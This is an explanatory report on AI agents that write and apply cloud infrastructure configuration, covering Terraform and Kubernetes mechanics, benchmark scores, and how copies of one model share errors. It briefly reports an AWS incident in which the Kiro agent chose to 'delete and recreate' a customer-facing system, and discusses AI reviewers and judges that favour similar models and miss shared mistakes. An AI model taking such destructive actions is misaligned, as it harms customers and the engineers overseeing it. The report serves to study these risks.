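# AI agents that write cloud infrastructure configuration, and how far a shared mistake could spread

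## How a configuration change reaches a cloud control plane, and where AI agents enter

Cloud computing providers rent out servers, storage, databases and networks over the internet. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. When a customer requests a server, the provider's software finds room for it on a physical computer, connects the server to a network and starts it. The settings in such requests, such as the number and size of servers, their network and who can access them, make up the configuration. Engineers commonly keep it in text files, and AI agents now write some of those files. An agent here means a language model that can use tools and work through several steps on its own. Some agents also have permission to apply changes.

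A configuration mistake can stop a service just as a broken machine can, and it can do so in many places at once. Most of the large outages that began with a faulty configuration or a fault in automation had no reported AI involvement, but they show how a mistake spreads, and an agent's mistake would spread the same way.

### Control plane, data plane and region

The control plane is the software that creates, configures and removes cloud resources. The data plane is the running resources, which serve traffic and store data. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces both terms to network routers, where the control plane works out the rules for moving packets and the data plane moves packets according to those rules. Launching a server on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, is a control-plane action, and the running server is part of the data plane.

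To launch an instance, the control plane has to find a physical host with spare capacity, allocate a network interface, prepare a disk volume, generate credentials and add firewall rules. AWS says this complexity is why control planes fail more often than data planes.

A running server already has its host, disk and address, so it can keep running when the control plane stops. AWS calls this static stability, and its *Static stability* defines the term as a system operating as normal, without needing any change, while something it depends on is down. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* gives the example of an EC2 control plane failure during which existing servers keep running. The failure affects customers who need a change at that moment, such as a shop whose traffic doubles and cannot add servers, or a company that loses a server and cannot launch another. AWS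 re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us east 1* therefore advises customers to start spare capacity in advance.

Static stability helps when the control plane has stopped, but not when it is working and carries out a wrong instruction, which is the more relevant case for agents. The control plane will delete a running server if the request is well formed and comes from someone with the right permissions.

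Providers also divide their platforms by geography. A region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one largely separate unit. Within it are smaller groups called availability zones, which have separate power and networking so that a fire in one zone leaves the others running. According to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), when Amazon designed its second region, in Ireland, it first considered a seamless global network in which its storage service S3 would behave as "one big S3", but chose isolated regions instead. Isolation is meant to keep a fault's blast radius, the set of systems and customers it can affect, within one region. There are exceptions, however, because AWS runs the control planes of a few global services, including identity management, from its Northern Virginia region.

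AWS promises to publish a summary of any event that has broad customer impact and meets one of several triggers, such as the failure of a significant percentage of control-plane requests. It lists 18 events from April 2011 to October 2025, and the titles of 11 place them in the Northern Virginia region. A fault that an agent caused inside one customer's account would never qualify, so the public record is heavily skewed towards large events.

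### A change through Terraform

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing the desired infrastructure in files, which a tool uses to make the changes. HashiCorp's Terraform is one of the most widely used of these tools.

An engineer edits a file, which might declare a database called "orders", its size and its network. Terraform keeps a separate record, the state, that links each entry in the file to a real object in the cloud. When someone asks for a plan, Terraform checks the real objects through the provider's control plane, compares them with the file and prints a Terraform plan, the list of changes it will make. According to its documentation, Terraform can create a resource, destroy it, update it in place or, where the provider's interface does not permit that update, destroy it and create it again. A colleague then reviews the change, usually as a comparison of the old and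 new file, ideally with the plan beside it. After approval, someone runs the apply step, and Terraform sends its requests to the control plane in order of dependency.

Suppose a security scan reports that the orders database stores its data unencrypted. An engineer, or an agent working through the scan's findings, adds one line to turn encryption on. In the file this looks like a pure improvement. But AWS cannot encrypt an existing database of this type in place, and the plan comes out like this:

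```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform will delete the database and create a new one that is encrypted but empty. Terraform's design notes explain that "replace" is shorthand for these two operations, and that deletion comes first by default. A setting called create_before_destroy reverses the order, as a user points out in the forum thread *Terraform destroys resources before updating dependent resources*, but it does not copy the data. Other settings in the file determine whether the data survive. If deletion protection is on, AWS refuses the request to delete the database. If Terraform is set to skip the final snapshot, the data are lost with the old database, except for any separate backups. If another resource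 depends on the database and also needs replacing, Terraform destroys that resource first and then the database, and recreates the database before the resource, so both are missing for a while.

The added line doesn't show that this edit will destroy the resource. That rule is in the plugin that connects Terraform to a given cloud. HashiCorp's *ForceNew* documents the marker that plugin developers use to declare that changing a value triggers a destroy-and-create cycle, and a reply to zuzuleinen in *Terrfaform execution plan* confirms that this is set by the plugin, not the user. In *Terraform forces undesirable replacement on resources*, the user dashraf posted a plan that would replace a set of network interfaces, and presumably the compute resources attached to them, although as far as the user knew nothing had changed. The reply pointed to the plan lines marked "forces replacement". A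 reviewer who reads only the edited file, whether a person or an agent, can't see that mark.

### A change through Kubernetes

Kubernetes is an open-source system, originally from Google, that runs software across a group of machines called a cluster. Its configuration files, called manifests, might declare that five copies of a web server should run.

A command-line tool sends the manifest to the cluster's API server, the entry point for every change. The API server checks who sent the request and whether they are allowed to make it, applies any other rules the cluster's owner has installed, and stores the declaration in a database. No web server has started yet. Programs called controllers watch the stored declarations. One of them detects that five copies are declared and none exist, so it creates an entry for each. A scheduler assigns each entry to a machine, and a program on that machine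 starts the copy.

Reconciliation means repeatedly changing a system until it matches its declared state. The controllers do this continuously, whereas Terraform acts only when someone runs it. If a machine fails overnight and leaves four copies where there should be five, a controller starts another. The controllers apply a wrong declaration in the same way. If an edit mistakenly changes five to zero, they remove every copy. If an engineer then restarts copies by hand without correcting the declaration, the controllers may remove them again.

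By default, Kubernetes introduces a new software version a few copies at a time, and the rollout stalls if the new copies fail their health checks. This is a small staged rollout, in which a change goes to a few places first and spreads only if they stay healthy. Kubernetes does not stage a change from five copies to zero in this way.

Many teams add another loop, using a tool such as Argo CD or Flux, that copies manifests from a shared repository into the cluster whenever the files change. Approving an edit then applies it to the cluster, so an agent that can merge changes into that repository can alter the live system without any cloud credentials.

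### What the providers use internally

Terraform and Kubernetes are mostly customers' tools, and they send requests to a provider's control plane from outside. The control plane is also software with its own configuration, which providers often manage with systems they built themselves.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have published outlines of how they configure their systems and release changes. A 2015 paper by Verma and colleagues describes Borg, the internal Google system whose lessons went into Kubernetes. Google's engineers declare Borg jobs in a configuration language made for the purpose. Amazon's online Builders' Library describes release pipelines that carry code, infrastructure and configuration changes to a small first target and then to regions in waves. Microsoft describes "safe deployment practices" for Azure, under which a change goes to test regions before the rest. These accounts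 cover the intended path of a change in much more detail than the exceptions to it. Much of what outsiders know about the exceptions comes from the providers' own reports after outages.

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have also set out rules for the systems that agents may touch. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues require every such system to offer a dry-run mode, which, like a Terraform plan, lets a person or a safety check predict the effect of a change before it is made. They also warn that returning to the last known good configuration, a stored earlier version, gets riskier when agents have submitted dozens of other changes in the meantime.

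### Where agents enter

An agent can be the author of a change, a reviewer of someone else's, an operator with permission to apply changes, or a responder that diagnoses and perhaps repairs a fault during an incident. Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025) introduced a coding agent called Kiro, a Security Agent whose work includes code review, and a DevOps Agent for incidents. AWS now lists AI agents among the usual ways customers deploy infrastructure as code.

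The jobs have since begun to merge. AWS made AWS Ops Agent, the successor to its DevOps Agent, generally available at its 2026 re:Invent conference, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. AWS sells it as a tool that reviews changes before deployment, investigates incidents and runs repairs the customer has approved. If one model does all of this, the same blind spot could let a bad change through and then make the resulting incident harder to diagnose.

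Those are products for customers. The providers' disclosures about agents on their own infrastructure are patchier and vary a lot by role.

Microsoft comes closest to describing agents that write infrastructure configuration. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) says that agents inside the company suggest long-term fixes to code and to infrastructure as code, and that people approve them "when required". It does not list which changes require approval. The AWS examples concern program code more than configuration. GeekWire reports that six engineers took 76 days to rebuild the engine that serves AI models on Amazon's Bedrock platform, a job originally estimated to take 30 developers 12 to 18 months. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* reports from a keynote that AWS has used agents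 with automated reasoning, a form of mathematical proof, to find and fix bugs in EC2 and in its databases Aurora and DynamoDB.

GeekWire also reports that Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president in charge of agents, used Kiro to rebuild a replication engine that underpins S3 and DynamoDB. He spent four nights correcting the agent step by step. Once he gave it a proper specification and a way to test its own output, it finished in about two hours, though he never shipped the result. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google describe engineering organisations that aim to quadruple the number of code changes as agents plan, write, review and submit them. The most useful figure here would be the share of a provider's production configuration changes that agents write, but no provider seems to have published it.

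**Reviewer.** Google requires the agent that writes code to be isolated from the agent that reviews it or defines its tests, so that one agent's bias does not pass to the other. Two isolated agents could still share a base model and whatever errors come with it. Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE* names Gemini as the base model behind Google's reliability agents, alongside versions tuned on internal data.

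According to AbdulAziz, Microsoft uses agents for code quality, security and deployment checks. AWS does not seem to have said publicly whether agents review changes to its own control planes. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports, citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers in Amazon's retail business must get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

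**Operator.** In describing an outage involving Kiro, The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. AWS replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and the company has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Google says its agents, by contrast, have identities separate from those of their developers, receive permissions only on demand, and must send any change through a gateway called Actus, which runs checks before acting.

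No account of a Microsoft agent with standing permission to make routine changes to Azure itself seems to be public, but Microsoft demonstrated a agent that makes changes with human approval in February 2026. After a person clicked to approve, the agent restored a web application's broken database connection by opening the database to the public network and adding a firewall rule. A tired engineer might well approve that exposure without thinking about it.

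**Responder.** Cloud providers have said the most about agents that respond to incidents. Google's AI Operator investigates an alert, picks a repair and waits to see whether the alert clears. It acts alone on minor incidents and needs a person's approval for critical operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it has run on thousands of incidents, but they give no success rate. Its repairs resemble those that Google Cloud describes for a related tool, which come from a fixed list that includes diverting traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. A fixed list rules out many mistakes, but an agent can still take a permitted action at a bad time. Google's engineers note that diverting traffic from one group of machines is low-risk on a normal day and high-risk at a regional peak. They also expect an AI failure to spread further and faster than a human operator's.

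According to a summary of an AWS talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the DevOps Agent found the root cause in 86% of more than 1,000 internal incidents, so it missed roughly one in seven. AWS's account of Amazon Ads also gives a figure of 86%, but that is the share of tickets that received an automated analysis, whether or not the analysis was correct. A wrong diagnosis does little harm if a person reads it before acting, but the Ads team has begun experimenting with further agents that take the diagnosis and ship a fix on their own.

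Microsoft's figures are the largest and the hardest to interpret. AbdulAziz reported in April 2026 that the company's agent had handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously in nine months. By 25 August, Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) gave totals of over 3,000 internal services and more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without people. That would be up to 750,000 incidents, about twenty times the April figure. Use may have grown that fast, or Microsoft may have changed what it counts. The reported savings also differ. Microsoft claimed in March that the agent saved over 20,000 engineering hours every month, while AbdulAziz gave some 50,000 hours for the whole nine months. These are marketing figures, and they are better evidence of heavy use than of any particular rate. GeekWire reports that another Microsoft agent, the Azure Copilot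 Observability Agent, investigates but will not restart a resource or change a configuration.

### Two ways for one fault to become many

A dependency cascade is a failure that spreads because other systems rely on the one that failed. For example, if all the shops on a street process card payments through one company and its system goes down, none of them can take cards, even though their tills still work. AWS's *Fault tolerance and fault isolation* describes the usual defence, which is to build modules that each contain their own failures, so that a failure in one does not spread to the next. The shops could protect themselves by having a second payment company.

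If the shops had nothing to do with one another but owned the same model of till, and its software could not handle 29 February, their tills would all stop working that morning. This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because each has the same fault. Neither a second payment company nor a spare till of the same model would help.

A shared agent mistake occurs when many instances of one model write or approve the same wrong change. It is the same kind of failure as the one in the tills example. In the encryption example, five hundred companies could run the same security scan, give the finding to the same model and receive the same edit. Those that applied it without reading the plan would each lose a database, even with no connection between them. Separate regions would not contain the mistake, because it would reach each region independently. If one of the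 affected companies ran a service that thousands of others relied on, its failure would also start a dependency cascade.

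## How often AI agents write infrastructure code correctly

Models from 2026 get between half and three-quarters of infrastructure benchmark tasks right on the first try, and scores rise when a model can read the error messages and try again. Most of those tasks involve creating something new in an empty account. Researchers have hardly measured how often an agent can change a running system without breaking it.

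Benchmarks also differ in what they count as correct. In the encryption example, the file has valid syntax if Terraform accepts it, and it deploys if AWS accepts the requests and the orders database starts. It matches the user's intent if the database has the size, network and encryption the user wanted. It is safe for existing systems if the shop keeps its orders and no other service loses its connection. The edit in that example has valid syntax, deploys and produces an encrypted database, but it deletes the orders.

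### New configurations from a written description

Much of the later work builds on IaC-Eval, a benchmark that Kon and colleagues published in 2024. It gives a model a description in plain English, such as a network with two subnets, and asks for Terraform code. The code has to produce a plan without errors, and the plan has to satisfy rules written for that task. The benchmark doesn't deploy the code. GPT-4 solved 19% of the 458 tasks on its first try, according to *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025). The same model scored 86.6% on a benchmark of short Python programs.

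That 19% is out of date. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, updated 186 of the tasks for current versions of Terraform and ran newer models on them. On the first try, GPT-5.4 solved 62.4%, GPT-4o solved 41.4%, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a model small enough to run on one graphics card, solved 14.0%. The gap between GPT-4's 19% and GPT-5.4's 62.4% slightly overstates the improvement, because Jouini also repaired faulty tasks that had rejected correct answers.

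Jouini found that of GPT-5.4's 70 failures, 28 broke Terraform's rules, 14 had valid syntax but produced no plan, and 28 produced a plan that did not meet the task's requirements. GPT-4o's score rose to 70.4% when it could consult documentation, and to 84.4% when it could also read the error messages and retry up to three times. Most of that gain came by the second attempt, and 16% of the tasks used up every retry. Of 14 configurations that still broke a task's rules, 11 passed once Jouini put the rules in the prompt, because the rules required particular labels, such as a bucket called "example", that the task description had not mentioned.

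In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) deployed the code that models wrote, because a plan only predicts what deployment will do. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks in CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code language. Each template went through a format check and a schema check, and was then deployed to a real AWS account that held no other resources. The test software deleted everything before the next attempt.

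On the first attempt, Claude 3.5 deployed 30.2% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 deployed 26.8%. GPT-4o, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models did worse. Given the error messages and up to 15 attempts, the two Claude models reached 95.5% and 92.8%, but GPT-4o reached only 55.2%. The Claude models achieved the paper's headline figure of 98% with hints from a cloud engineer who could see the reference answer, so the figures without hints better indicate how an agent performs alone.

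The models were much better at writing templates that deployed than templates that did what the user wanted. For 51 of the tasks, a cloud engineer listed the required resources and settings, and Zhang and colleagues compared each model's last template with that list. On average, 58.8% of the templates had all the required resources, but only 25.2% had both the resources and the settings. The task descriptions were often vague, so some mismatches are reasonable choices that differ from the engineer's. Even so, a clean deployment is weak evidence that a template does what the user asked.

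### Edits to existing code

Engineers rarely start from an empty file, and *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tests models on changes to existing projects. Its 100 tasks come from 34 codebases that use AWS CDK, a toolkit that lets engineers describe infrastructure in a language such as Python and generates a CloudFormation template from that code. The model receives the project, ten files on average, and an instruction such as adding an entry point to a web interface. Unit tests check the resulting template, again without deploying it.

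The paper appeared in 2026, but the 20 models it tested date from early 2025 or before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 34%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29% and OpenAI's o3 at 23%. With a second attempt and the full test output, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%. Tarasova and colleagues warn that this gain may be overstated, because the test output often contains the exact value the test expects, and a model can copy it without diagnosing the fault.

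These tasks are closer to an engineer's daily work than IaC-Eval's, but they provide only configuration files, with no running system. As a result, an edit that renames a database, which would make AWS replace it, could pass every test.

### Whether the code is secure

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 scenarios drawn from IaC-Eval, with 510 attempts per model. Claude Opus 4 produced valid code with a working plan in 71% of its attempts, GPT-5.4 in 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59%. The other four models, all small, ranged from 16% to 64%. The study also ran two security scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on the models' code to flag risky settings, such as an unencrypted disk or a storage bucket open to the public.

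When the prompt did not mention security, none of the three large models wrote any configurations that passed every Checkov rule, and each wrote at most five that passed Trivy. When the prompt listed the rules in detail, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4's valid configurations passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. GPT-5.4 did better with general security advice than with the detailed list. With the list, it added encryption keys and logs, but Trivy could not resolve the links between them.

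These pass rates make the code look worse than it is, because a configuration fails if it breaks even one rule, and the rules vary in importance. The two that the models broke most often in Vargas and colleagues' study require a storage bucket to send event notifications and to keep a copy in another region, and many well-configured buckets do neither. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the templates passed 75.3% of the individual Checkov rules, but only 8.4% of the templates passed all the rules that applied to them. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds that most such studies have no human baseline. Without one, a high count of findings could mean that the models make many mistakes, that they write more infrastructure per file, or that the scanner flags nearly everything.

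### Kubernetes, and the newest models

The most recent scores come from *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), whose 136 tasks cover packaging an application into an image, connecting several services on one machine, and running them on Kubernetes. The agent works in a live test environment, where it can build and test as it goes, with a limit of 35 to 55 tool calls. When it submits, the grading software keeps only the configuration files, destroys the environment and rebuilds everything from those files, so repairs the agent made by hand on the running system don't count.

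To pass a task, the system must build, start, stay healthy, answer requests correctly and meet the written specification, which may ban plain-text passwords or set the number of copies. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 75.0% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 72.8%, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro 69.9% each, DeepSeek V4 Flash 66.2%, GPT-5.6 Luna 63.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 52.9%. The gaps near the top are small enough to be due to chance.

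All seven models did better at repairing a broken configuration (82.0% on average) than at writing a new one (51.3%). The two sets contain different tasks, and a repair starts from a configuration that is mostly right, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether repair is the safer job to give an agent.

Several of those models are the smaller, cheaper members of their families. In July 2026, Ding and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5 on a few tasks. It solved 11 of the first 12, and the instructions for the one it failed had left out an important step. It then solved four of ten tasks that all seven other models had failed. Both trials used older versions of the tasks and were far too small to give a success rate, but they suggest that the table below understates what the strongest agents of late 2026 can do.

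| Benchmark | Tasks | A leading model's first submission | Valid syntax | Deployment | User's intent | Safety for running systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IaC-Eval | 458 in Terraform | GPT-4, 19% | Yes | Plan only | Yes | No |
| DPIaC-Eval, Zhang and colleagues | 153 in CloudFormation | Claude 3.5, 30% deployed | Yes | Yes | On 51 tasks | No |
| SWE-InfraBench, Tarasova and colleagues | 100 edits in AWS CDK | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 34% | Yes | No | Yes | No |
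| IaC-Eval v2, Jouini | 186 in Terraform | GPT-5.4, 62% | Yes | Plan only | Yes | No |
| Security study, Vargas and colleagues | 17 scenarios in Terraform | Claude Opus 4, 71% with a working plan | Yes | Plan only | No | No, scans files only |
| FDE-Bench, Ding and colleagues | 136 in Docker, Compose and Kubernetes | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 75% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Khan and colleagues report a higher figure, 74% for GPT-5 on IaC-Eval when it works inside their system of eight cooperating agents. However, the caption of their main results table describes that column as "placeholder values", so the figure should be left out of any table comparing results.

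### What the errors are, and what would catch them

The most common error in several of these studies is a setting that does not exist. It may be made up, belong to another service or come from an old version. In SWE-InfraBench, syntax errors, mainly misused settings, accounted for 40% to 85% of each model's failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote storage-bucket settings that Terraform's AWS plugin had dropped. Terraform rejects such code before contacting the cloud, so the error wastes time but does no damage.

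Stronger models make this mistake less often, but they make errors in the references between resources, which validation catches. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 caused most of their validation failures by referring to a resource they had never defined. GPT-5.4 also wrote circular references, in which an encryption key needed a log to exist first and the log needed the key.

In Vargas and colleagues' study, 346 of the 413 failed plans stopped because the code declared a variable without giving it a value. This was also the most common type of fault in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, often because the model assumed that a network or a login key already existed. That assumption is wrong in an empty test account but often right in a company's real account, where engineers keep such values in a separate file.

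| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Invented or outdated setting | Validation |
| Reference to something undefined, or a circular one | Validation, sometimes only the plan |
| Missing value | The plan in Terraform, the deployment in CloudFormation |
| Made-up value, such as the name of a machine image that no longer exists | Often only the deployment |
| Missing constraint, such as encryption or network logging | A policy check, if someone wrote the rule |
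| Over-broad permission | A policy check for obvious cases, a person for the rest |
| Wrong size, setting or resource | A reviewer who knows what the user wanted |
| Service that starts but never becomes healthy | A test deployment or a staged rollout |
| Deletion or replacement of something in use | The plan shows it, but a person or a policy has to stop it |

Permissions are hard to check because the right answer depends on the job. A policy can reject a rule that lets anyone do anything, but it can't detect that a billing program shouldn't read medical records. Jouini found that tasks about access rights had the lowest pass rate of any large group. GPT-4o solved 56% of them even with documentation and retries. Many of the failures came from badly formed rules, which would have stopped the change from going through. A benchmark can also reward broad permissions. One sample instruction in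 SWE-InfraBench asks for access to "any transcribe action on all resources", so a model has to write a sweeping permission to pass.

Kubernetes systems can build correctly and then fail to start or stay healthy, a fault that no plan shows. This accounted for 110 of the 313 failures in FDE-Bench. A staged rollout would normally stop such a change at the health check, but the agent often writes that check too, and a careless one removes the safeguard. Ding and colleagues submitted configurations with an empty check, which reports success whatever the service is doing. These passed the readiness stage, and only later tests that sent real requests exposed them.

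The overall failure rate is a poor guide to the risk of outages, because most failed attempts stop with an error message before anything changes. The more dangerous failures are those that appear to work. In Jouini's study, 28 of GPT-5.4's 186 first attempts, or 15%, produced a clean plan for the wrong infrastructure. In FDE-Bench, 151 of 952 submissions, or 16%, started, stayed healthy and then misbehaved or broke the specification. The two rates are close partly by chance, because some of Jouini's cases are only disputes over naming and the FDE-Bench figure pools seven models. Still, as a rough guide, about one submission in seven passed the early checks but was wrong. Few of those would have caused an outage, since many had faults like a missing setting or an image over its size limit.

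### Why the scores do not carry over to a live control plane

In an empty account, a plan can only create resources, so a model can't lose marks for deleting any. The encryption line from the orders example would get full marks there and pass a scanner's checks. If the live database were in the account, the plan would include deleting it, but Terraform would still report a successful plan because a planned deletion is not an error. The plan tests that Jouini and Vargas and colleagues used would count it as a pass.

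The gains from retrying also depend on the empty account. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the models revised their code based on failed deployments, and the test software cleaned up after each one. On a live platform, every failed attempt changes real infrastructure and can leave half-created resources behind because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, Terraform has no built-in way to roll back. Jouini's retries used only validation, the plan and a policy check, none of which alters the cloud, so a company could get that improvement safely.

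The test tasks are also smaller than many production networks. Zhang and colleagues' tasks average seven resources each, and 45% of Jouini's have just one. A production network may carry hundreds of services whose configuration sits in other teams' files. An agent that tightens a firewall rule sees the rule and perhaps the plan, but neither lists a payment service that uses the open port. The tests also have no live traffic, apart from the test requests in FDE-Bench, so a correct change that cuts every connection for a minute scores the same as one that cuts none.

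Some of the differences between benchmarks and real work favour the agent. Real teams supply the missing values, have examples to copy and often have someone to ask. Ding and colleagues had one junior engineer direct Claude Sonnet 5 through 25 tasks. Together they solved 23, while the model alone solved 18, but the engineer also used a better tool and the gap could be due to chance. How well agents would do at a cloud provider is even less certain, because these benchmarks use public tools and providers run much of their platform on private ones. A general model has seen little of these private tools, but a provider can tune its own model on them.

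The closest thing to evidence from real projects is *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of proposed changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. It labels each change by what it does to the infrastructure, and separately flags changes that widen someone's access and changes that destroy or replace a resource holding data. The flag for destructive changes had only three positive cases, too few to give a rate, and the study treats it as tentative. A proposed change may also never reach a running system.

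## Whether copies of one model make the same mistake

Suppose a model gets one in seven infrastructure changes wrong, and a thousand companies ask it for the same change on the same day. If its errors are random, about 140 companies get a bad change. If its errors depend on the task, either nearly all of them do or nearly none do. The average error rate can be the same in both cases, so a benchmark score does not distinguish them.

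Copies of one model fail on the same tasks far more often than chance would predict, and so do different models, though to a lesser extent. The evidence comes from exam questions, programming puzzles and package names that models invented, and none of it comes from infrastructure code.

### Where a shared error comes from

Every copy of a model runs on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. If the training text had few examples of changing a live database, every copy has the same gap. That is how the five hundred unconnected companies in the encryption example could all get the same edit.

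Copies can also share context, the text a model reads before it answers. Many repositories contain an instruction file that tells agents about the team's conventions. Many projects call the same Terraform modules, which are packaged pieces of configuration, and agents look up documentation as they work. Suppose a platform team writes in its standard instruction file that databases should skip the final snapshot, because that makes test databases easier to delete. Agents follow the rule in forty repositories, including some that describe production databases, and a different model would probably follow it too.

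When a second copy of the model reviews the change, it may have the same gap as the author and let the error through.

### Random sampling

Language models choose each word partly at random, so two copies of one model often answer the same request with different text, which is one reason to doubt that they would make the same mistake.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) studied how models sometimes tell users to install packages that don't exist. Packages are pieces of software that a tool downloads by name from a public registry. Across 576,000 code samples from 16 models, the researchers found 205,474 distinct invented names. They then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%, so the randomness in sampling changed some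 mistakes much more than others.

Most invented packages remain even when the model's randomness is turned off. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared ordinary sampling with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. Greedy decoding reduced the share of Python packages that were invented from 24.7% to 19.3%, so about four-fifths of the problem remained. Both rates are far above those of leading models because some of the models tested were very small. Greedy decoding also makes copies answer the same prompt in the same way, so they all make the mistakes that remain.

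Whole programs written by the same model also tend to fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, programming language and prompt style, with moderate randomness. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then simulated majority votes among three or five of the rest. With three programs from the same model, voting achieved only 27% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. With five, it achieved 24%.

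The overlap was larger on unusual inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs that failed in different ways often shared a cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, mostly because they used the overall size of a grid but not the layout of its values. Counting only identical failures would have understated how much those programs had in common.

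*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) compared how often two agents failed together when they used the same model and when they used different ones. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another, and a program scored both. When both agents used Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. When one of them used another company's model, they failed together on 79%. Both figures are high partly because a bad handoff can spoil the second agent's work, whichever model it uses, so the gap between them is better evidence of what sharing a model adds than either figure alone.

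### Differing local context

Agents at five hundred companies would read different text, because each company has its own repository. This should help where the local text contains something the model doesn't know. For example, an instruction file with the line "never replace the orders database" could prevent the encryption mistake at one company while agents at the others make it.

Rewording the request helps much less. Nogueira and colleagues used three prompt styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Voting among three programs achieved 41% of the possible improvement when they all came from one style, and 44% when the styles were mixed. But all three styles gave the model the same facts about the problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding a warning to a repository.

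Agents within one company, or among customers who use the same vendor's templates, share much of their context. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers who vote on a change, with two votes enough to approve it. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe change in 97.3% of cases. Giving them different models lowered this only to 96.8%, but separate sources of evidence lowered it to 6.7%. The simulation's rules fixed how evidence affected the reviewers, so these numbers illustrate an argument rather than measure real models. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for AI review of infrastructure changes, assumes that reviewers with a common prompt template or document collection may fail together unless data show otherwise.

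Even without measurements, there is good reason to expect models that rely on the same documentation to repeat its errors. If the documentation says an encryption change is safe for a live database, three models that repeat the claim still provide only one source for it. Someone would have to check it elsewhere, for instance in the Terraform plan. Human teams have the same problem with shared modules, since a faulty module reaches every project that adopts it. Many teams limit this by fixing the module version, so that projects update at different times.

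### The same model as author and reviewer

The best evidence on review comes from tests in which one model marks another's answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) gave nine models no answer key and had them mark 39 models' answers to thousands of hard exam questions. They then compared each mark with how similar the marking model was to the model it marked.

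Measuring likeness takes some care, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, removes this expected agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every answer.

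Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was deserved, since strong judges resemble other strong models, which give better answers. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key.

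*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias. A model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

An infrastructure reviewer can have more information than these judges, who had only their own knowledge. If a copy of the author model sees the Terraform plan, it can read that the orders database "must be replaced", even if it would never have predicted this. The reviewer is most likely to miss a mistake when it sees only the edited file, or when both copies misunderstand what the user wanted.

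### Several models

Using models from different companies avoids shared weights but only partly reduces shared mistakes, because the models learn from overlapping text and perform poorly on many of the same tasks.

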